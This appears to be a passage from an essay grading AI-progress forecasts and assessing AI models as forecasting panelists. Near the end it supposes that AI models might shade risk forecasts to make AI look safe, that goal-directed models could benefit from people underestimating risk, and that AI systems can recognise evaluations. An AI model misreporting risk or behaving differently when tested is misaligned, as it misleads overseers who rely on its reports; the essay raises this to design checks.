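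The rules also require five specialists to agree that AI's part was original and important, and that people probably couldn't have produced the solution without it. They might find it hard to agree on the fluid equations, because two human researchers were working on the problem when OpenAI set its agents to it. Smithsonian Magazine's *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem* describes a dispute over who deserves the credit.

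Mayland's probability for 2030 was 40%, twice the median, mainly because of the remark by Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, that had divided LEAP's panelists. Hassabis had said in January 2025 that the company might be a year and a half from a solution, and press reports suggested he meant the fluid equations. A rival company solved that problem in September 2026, two months later than his estimate. The panelists who dismissed Hassabis as a salesman were following a sensible rule for such statements, but this time it led them to disregard useful information.

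### Scoring *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, the scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over its own research, makes many numerical predictions with dates. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compares them with what happened and calculates a pace for each, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. For example, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when the scenario came out, and the scenario's leading company reaches $500 billion two months later, in June 2025. OpenAI reached $500 billion in about October, so its valuation grew at roughly a third of the predicted pace.

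Overall, they found that progress on measurable quantities was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gives 75%, so the result depends partly on how they group the predictions. Like the AI Digest respondents, they had overestimated scores on SWE-Bench, predicting 85% by mid-2025, when the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

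The length of tasks that AI can complete grew at 0.66 times the pace shown in the graph the group published with the scenario. That graph contained an error, and growth was 1.04 times the pace of the trajectory the group's model should have produced. A strict judge would score the published graph, since that is what readers saw.

By August 2026, the group's estimate of the overall pace had risen to 70–90%. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported that progress was ahead of the scenario on one important measure. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused some 80% of the speed-up. The group calculated that AI was speeding up progress 1.7 times, five months earlier than in the scenario. METR's estimate covers only one company and is rough, since METR would not have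 been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. But less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive of the group's models had implied less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

The most aggressive published scenario predicted faster progress than occurred on most measures in 2025, then slower progress than occurred on a central measure in 2026. Its forecasters called 2027 the most likely single year for AGI, but their median dates were somewhat later. Progress at 80% of the scenario's pace may therefore be close to what they expected.

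### Todd's ranking of the forecasters

In October 2026 Todd compared how all these groups' forecasts had done over the previous 18 months. By Todd's account, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most, and experts did better but still expected it to be slower than it was. Company leaders were a little too optimistic. Readers would have done well to assume that anything the leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months. Todd rates *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts.

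Hindsight can't have altered most of the numbers, because panelists had recorded them with LEAP in advance. It could still have affected which forecasts Todd chose to discuss. Scoring forecasts before their deadlines also introduces a bias, because a record score can only rise. If the median expert predicts 75% by 2030 and AI scores 94% in 2026, the forecast is already too low. If AI had instead been stuck at 45%, nobody could yet have said the forecast was too high. An interim review will therefore find many underestimates and few overestimates, even if a panel makes equal numbers of both. For example, LEAP's forecast that self-driving cars will provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips in 2030 could turn out far too high, but reviewers can't count it as an overestimate until then.

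That bias doesn't fully explain the pattern, because forecasters also underestimated AI on most of the capability questions from the XPT and AI Digest, which had reached their deadlines. But results on many of Todd's examples (FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro, METR's task lengths) depend on the general ability of the best models, so they support the ranking less firmly than independent tests would.

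The verdict on company leaders depends the most on which statements are chosen. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists well-known public predictions. As of September, it had settled five, and four were misses. Three of the misses were recent statements by company leaders. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had predicted that AI would write 90% of code, Sam Altman of OpenAI that agents would join the workforce, and Elon Musk that AI would be smarter than any human, all by the end of 2025. The fourth was an older prediction that radiologists would become obsolete. Five is a tiny sample, and the ledger deliberately collects the most prominent predictions, which are likely to be the boldest. It also counts a prediction that comes true a year late as a miss, while Todd's account treats it as only a little too optimistic.

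The ranking also describes forecasts from a particular period. By spring 2026, LEAP's superforecasters expected AI to handle eight-hour tasks two years sooner than the experts expected. Not all forecasts have underestimated AI, either. In the first ESPAI survey, in 2016, 352 researchers forecast 32 milestones, and Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged that up to 2023 they had got the overall pace "just right".

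### Why the forecasts were too low

Todd blames part of the error on thinking about test scores in percentage points instead of on a logarithmic scale. That probably misled some people, but it can't explain LEAP's forecasts on LiveCodeBench Pro. The best models had solved one problem in 15. The median expert expected a rise to 14% in 2026, which would multiply the odds of a right answer by about 2.3 in a year, and then to 33% by 2030, which would multiply them by only about 1.3 a year. Even on the scale Todd recommends, that is a sharp slowdown after the first year.

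The task-length forecasts show the same thing more clearly, since a doubling time already allows for exponential growth. LEAP's median forecasts continue the trend until December 2026, but after that the implied doubling time rises from seven months to three years. The medians for the two dates may come from different people, but that could hardly explain so large a change. Todd expected a smaller slowdown, compromising between the faster recent trend and the older one. Even the AI Futures Project had assumed a doubling time of 5.5 months, which it shortened to between 4 and 4.5 months in April 2026.

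Expecting a slowdown is reasonable, because most exponential trends end, and a forecaster who always predicts that the current one will continue for five years will sometimes be badly wrong. The panelists' mistake was to expect the slowdown so soon without a specific reason for the timing. In the XPT, extending the trend did at least as well as the median forecast of 169 people.

Outdated baselines made forecasts measurably less accurate, and organisers could have prevented this. LEAP originally gave panelists a starting value of 2% for the share of work hours assisted by AI, so those who answered 4% for the end of 2025 were forecasting that the share would double. It reached 5.7%, which was only about 40% above the revised starting midpoint of 4.1%. These panelists overestimated how fast use would grow, but their forecasts were still too low because the baseline was too low.

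None of these explanations covers the mathematics forecasts well, because there was no past trend to extrapolate. AI had solved none of the Millennium problems, and people had solved one. Todd had expected a larger gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new ideas. Mayland started from how long the problems had been open, which was about a century on average. Both were reasonable starting points for predicting what mathematicians would do, but AI was a new kind of participant. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted anything like the results of 2026. He made his forecast in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

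### Where caution did better

Most forecasters, including Todd, expected AI to have no large effects on employment or economic growth by now, and Todd finds that they were right. Some AI Digest respondents expected more than 5% of Americans to name technology as the country's main problem, but the figure stayed below 1%. These respondents had often reasoned that job losses and safety fears would alarm the public.

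These successes were easy to achieve, though. Employment, output and opinion normally change slowly, so anyone who predicts little change over 18 months will usually be right, as the no-change rule was in the XPT. LEAP's longer-range forecasts will be a harder test. It asked how the number of white-collar, blue-collar and service jobs would change by January 2028 and January 2031, and what share of new staff at the 15 largest technology companies would have a year's experience or less. The median expert expected that share to stay near its low of 7% until 2040, compared with 15% in 2019 and 2023. Unlike a one-year forecast, that one will fail if AI reduces junior hiring further or companies start recruiting beginners again over that period.

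AI revenue grew much faster than almost anyone had forecast, while the effects on total output and employment remained small. Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel as saying, roughly, that optimists are right about what AI can do and sceptics are right about how useful it is. Epoch thinks the 2025 survey largely supports this, except on revenue, and that exception has since grown. LEAP's superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and Todd reports that they passed $100 billion in July. In *AI 2027*, the largest company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion.

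## AI models as panel members

AI has progressed faster than most panels predicted, and models are now good enough at forecasting to join a panel. An organiser can add a model's forecast to those of the human members, have models play every role in a simulated panel, or give human experts a model that finds evidence and summarises arguments.

Adding a forecast is the simplest of these. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), for example, lists forecasts from three AI companies next to those of political experts and Metaculus users. Companies like these run a language model inside software that searches for news, splits the question into parts and combines several answers. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval*, good software of this kind improves forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying model, but it can't turn a weak model into a leading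 one.

### Level with the superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute compares AI systems with superforecasters on ForecastBench, which has two kinds of question. Software generates "dataset" questions from regularly updated statistics, such as share prices, economic indicators and records of armed conflict. "Market" questions come from forecasting sites and more often concern one-off events. A system joins the main ranking 50 days after it enters the benchmark, so its first results come from questions that resolve within weeks.

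In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* put several AI systems level with superforecasters. The best system was from Cassi AI. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap as large as the one between their scores would arise by chance 41% of the time. The figure was about 15% for the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. These results are consistent with equal accuracy but don't prove it, because a test can miss a small difference. The comparison also relies on superforecasters who last answered in 2024, when the questions were different. The institute adjusts for this statistically, but the adjustment becomes less reliable every year. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

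Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the result. The company sells forecasts by human superforecasters, so it has a stake, but its objections are specific. Some "market" questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, are really questions about data. Systems may also copy the market's current price, and the forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Copying helps a system score well on ForecastBench, but it wouldn't help a panel whose questions have no market.

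Metaculus hides the human professionals' forecasts from the bots in its FutureEval contests so that the bots can't copy them. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) describes the spring 2026 contest, in which bots answered 297 questions and ten professionals answered 99 of them. Typical questions were how many cars Tesla would deliver that quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing before 15 March. The professionals had three days for each question and the bots had 90 minutes. Metaculus chose a team of the ten best bots by their results on the other questions, so a bot couldn't join through luck on the 99 used to compare the team with the professionals.

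For a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score is

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

where both probabilities are for the outcome that occurred. If the professionals gave it 80% and the bots gave it 70%, the bots score −13.4. Zero is a tie.

| Contest | Bot team's average score |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
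| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did. A score of −0.26 means they gave it about a quarter of one percent less. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that if the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large 93.5% of the time. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far worse than the best ten, because the extra bots were weaker and their errors evidently didn't cancel out.

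On questions that resolve within a few months, then, the best systems are about as accurate as the best people.

### Research for human experts

AI's main advantage is how much it can read. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, estimates that a model can do in half an hour the research and analysis that would take a skilled forecaster a week. One system, from a company de Neufville works with, interpreted Amharic election results published by Ethiopia's election board and followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel plans. Top human forecasters already use AI to find information.

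Summarizing research is the easiest use of AI models to defend, because experts can check the summaries against their sources. De Neufville notes that the systems can't read some web pages, are sometimes too confident and miss connections that other forecasters would make. If all 12 members of a panel read the same summary and it omits an important study, they will all make the same mistake. Members can limit the damage by writing down a first estimate before they read the summary.

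### A Delphi panel made of language models

Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, replaced everyone in a Delphi study, including the organiser, with language models. The researchers described the quantity they wanted to estimate, supplied the evidence, and gave each of five copies of one model a different expert role. For questions about cyberattacks, the roles were a network defender, a specialist in taking malware apart, an AI security researcher, an intelligence analyst and a compliance officer. Each role included a career history and a way of reasoning.

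The rounds then run as in an ordinary Delphi study. Each copy gives an estimate, a plausible range and a written reason. A model acting as mediator writes an anonymous summary, which the copies read before they answer again. The researchers usually take the mean or median of the final answers.

Nobody knows the true values of most quantities in a risk model, so Lorenz and Fritz first tried the method on numbers they could check. They used three published sets of hacking tasks for AI systems. Each time, they hid one system's success rate and had the panel estimate it from the other results and a description of the system. The table gives the average error in percentage points.

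| Set of tasks | GPT-5.1 panel | Claude Opus 4.1 panel | Guessing the average of the other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 5.7 | 6.1 | 12.3 |
| Cybench | 4.5 | 4.9 | 20.0 |
| CyberGym | 5.6 | 4.9 | 16.7 |

The correlation between estimated and actual success rates was between 0.91 and 0.98. Memory doesn't explain this, because the errors were about three to four times as large when Lorenz and Fritz had the models recall the Cybench results without any context. The panels also did much worse without the names and descriptions of the AI systems, so their estimates depended on the evidence.

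These results are good, but the task was fairly easy because the panel could see how similar systems had performed. Lorenz and Fritz ran only one round of answers, so the test can't show whether the models gain anything from exchanging reasons. The panelists' plausible ranges contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the set of tasks.

They then repeated three studies that had used human experts. In one, experts estimated how likely attackers were to succeed in developing malware with the help of AI models of different abilities. The GPT-5.1 panel's answers differed from one human panel's by 5.0 points on average, while the two human panels differed from each other by 16.6. Agreement was worse where the experts had to go far beyond known figures. In a study of ransomware, the experts started from a figure of ten groups of attackers. For the most capable AI, the human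 median rose to 30 groups, GPT-5.1's to 27 and Opus 4.1's to 175. In a study of melting ice sheets, both models' median estimates of sea-level rise by 2050 under strong warming were about 65 millimetres, roughly half the human experts' 120.

The expert roles made less difference than the choice of model. In the first round of the ransomware study, two roles played by the same model differed by 2.4 points on average, while the same role played by two different models differed by 4.8. After the mediator's summary, the gap between roles fell to 0.5 points, but the gap between models was still 4.4. An organiser who wants varied opinions should therefore use models from several developers before inventing more roles.

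The ransomware study also shows how a second round can make an estimate worse. The experts had to estimate the average ransom. According to their worksheet, 30% of victims paid, and those who did paid $550,000 on average. The human experts started from $550,000, which was the intended reading. In each model panel, four of the five copies multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000. The mediator then told the Opus panel that one estimate was notably higher than the others. That estimate came from the only copy that had read the question correctly, and the copy cut it from $575,000 to $275,000. The one GPT-5.1 copy that had read the question correctly kept its figure and explained that the others had probably mixed two quantities.

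When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, every copy's first estimate was within 6% of $550,000. Repeating the whole ransomware study with GPT-5.1 cost about $11 and took 11 minutes, whereas a Delphi study with people typically takes three or four months. An organiser who doesn't trust the models' estimates could still use such a panel to find ambiguous questions before human experts see them.

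### Weekly forecasts of catastrophe

In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute began publishing AI models' forecasts of much rarer events. According to its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), several leading models forecast catastrophic risks every week. Each model searches the web independently and submits its probabilities with a short explanation and its main sources. The four models at launch were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. The headline figure is the models' median forecast.

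LEAP's experts had answered similar questions in May and June, including what they would expect if AI progress by 2030 were slow or rapid. The table shows the estimated probability that AI causes a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity. Its figures come from two Forecasting Research Institute reports, *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) and *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which covers that LEAP survey.

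| Deadline | Four AI models | LEAP experts | LEAP experts, if progress is slow | LEAP experts, if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 6% | 2% | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 12.3% | 5% | 2% | 10% |

The models' figures for 2050 and 2100 are more than twice the experts' overall figures, and higher even than the experts' figures if progress is rapid. LEAP's questions counted deaths over a five-year period, while AIRO's counted deaths from a single event. The models also had three more months of news. Neither difference seems large enough to explain the gap.

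The models and the experts disagree mostly about AI rather than about catastrophes in general. The models put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2050 at 8.5%, and the experts put it at 4.2%. Subtracting the AI figures leaves about 2.5 points for the models and 2.2 for the experts, though subtracting medians is only approximate.

The four models' median forecast for 2050 was 6%, but Opus 5 gave only 1.5%. The highest forecast was 7.5%, from GPT-6 Astra, so the other two models must both have given at least 4.5%. Opus 5 was therefore closer to the human experts than to any other model on the dashboard.

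### Why agreement between models proves little

In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers one of ESPAI's 2023 questions about AI causing human extinction or a similar loss of power.

| | 241 AI models | 1,321 AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |
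| Standard deviation | 4.6 points | 23.0 points |

The models may agree closely because they learn from much of the same text, including the published results of surveys like ESPAI, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. The models referred to surveys, forecasters, researchers or other experts in 18% of their explanations. An organiser who adds a model's forecast of 10% to a panel's answers may partly be counting earlier experts twice. Newer models also agreed more closely than older ones, so the problem may be growing.

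If the errors of 100 equally good models have a correlation of 0.9, averaging their forecasts is about as accurate as averaging those of 1.1 independent models. Nobody knows the true correlation for questions about catastrophe, but AIRO's choice of four models from two companies doesn't help reduce it.

Human experts read the same papers, but their answers to this question were five times as spread out as the models' answers. More importantly, the models don't only repeat an average. A typical model's estimate rose from 7.0% among the cheapest models to 13.2% among the most expensive, which tend to be more capable. Kauk suggests that capable models' estimates might reflect some information about their own abilities, but adds that the data don't show this. Researchers could test the idea by training a model without the published estimates and comparing its answers.

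### Distant and conditional questions

ForecastBench and FutureEval show that AI systems are good at questions about the next few weeks or months. After discussing the harder kinds of forecast with staff of the Forecasting Research Institute, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) listed open tests in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*.

One open question is whether AI can make conditional forecasts, such as how likely a stock-market crash is if a certain party wins the next election. The institute tested this about a year earlier and found that models did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions. The researchers Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought the models were still worse than top superforecasters. They were preparing a new test.

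It is also unclear whether AI can forecast causes. A model might correctly forecast that the economy will be weak if a certain party wins, but the party might win because the economy is already weak. The forecast wouldn't show that electing the party harms the economy. AIRO's conditional forecasts have the same difficulty. When each model assumed that AI would be more capable in March 2027 than it had forecast, its probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of about 1.4. But capabilities might advance quickly because governments had relaxed their rules, and the lax rules could account for some of the extra danger.

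A forecaster can reduce this problem by specifying more of the circumstances, but ten yes-or-no circumstances already make 1,024 combinations. No human panel would work through them all, but a model could at modest cost. The institute is using *Freeciv*, a strategy game, to test how good the model's answers are. Researchers can load a saved game, change one thing and play on many times, which they can't do with a real election.

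Alexander also asks whether AI can forecast AI. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. OpenAI solved one in September, which gives that forecast a Brier score of about 0.90. The AI forecasters had caught up with the top human ones, but on this subject they made the same kind of mistake.

The main argument for using AI models anyway is that people have not shown skill on such long-range questions either. That is a reason to compare the two, as AIRO allows, but not to assume that accuracy in forecasting quarterly car deliveries carries over to forecasts for 2100.

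### A possible stake in the answer

A panel that worries about conflicts of interest among AI companies' staff should also worry about them in the companies' models. Companies decide how to train their models, and they could gain from answers that make AI look safe or make their own caution look necessary. If advanced models come to have their own goals, they might also benefit from people underestimating the risk.

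Kauk's results show little sign of a simple bias towards reassurance. The models' median estimate was twice the researchers', and in 88% of answers they named loss of control over AI as the most likely cause of disaster. Models from Chinese developers gave somewhat higher estimates than those from American developers. But training could also have taught the models to express concern, so these results don't show that the answers are honest. A panel could learn more by comparing a model's accuracy on resolved questions about AI with its accuracy on other subjects. If a company's models repeatedly gave too low a probability to AI accidents but not to floods or epidemics, the panel would have good reason to discount their forecasts.

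That check assumes that a model behaves the same way when forecasting a real danger as it does in a test. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop where experts raised the concern that AI systems can recognise evaluations.

### Checking forecasts of rare events

Suppose one forecaster puts the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.47% and another puts it at 5%. If no catastrophe occurs, the first will have given that outcome a 99.53% chance and the second 95%. The evidence would then favour the first forecaster by only 1.05 to 1, although their estimates differ by a factor of about ten.

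Risk modellers therefore break a catastrophe into steps that they can study separately, such as how many groups attempt an attack, how often they succeed and how much damage follows. Jackson and colleagues note that one current method gets these numbers from both human experts and models that simulate experts. Most such calculations assume that the numbers are independent, but if the same model supplies all of them, one bias can affect every step. Multiplying ten factors that are each 10% too high gives a result 2.6 times the correct one.

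Past data are of limited help. The 22 experts at the workshop pointed out that estimates of the damage from past incidents differ between sources, and that records of cyberattacks rarely show whether AI played a part. As more attackers use AI, researchers will also lose the baseline of attacks made without it. They may then have to measure AI's contribution in experiments that compare volunteers with and without access to a model. Jackson and colleagues add that human experts also struggle without data to calibrate on, so replacing the models with people wouldn't solve the problem.

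Lorenz and Fritz accept that nobody can validate such estimates directly, so they propose tests that any reliable method should pass, such as accurately estimating similar quantities whose values are known. These tests can rule out an unreliable method, but a method that passes on hacking tasks could still be wrong about pandemics.

Less extreme events offer a better test. LEAP's median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028, and a 50% chance by 2030, that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would block an AI system's first public release on safety grounds. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, but this didn't count as a block because the company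 had already released them. The experts expected cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to rise from nearly $21 billion in 2025 to $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow, and to $70 billion if it is rapid. If organisers put these questions to AI models now, they can start comparing the models' accuracy with the panel's within a few years.
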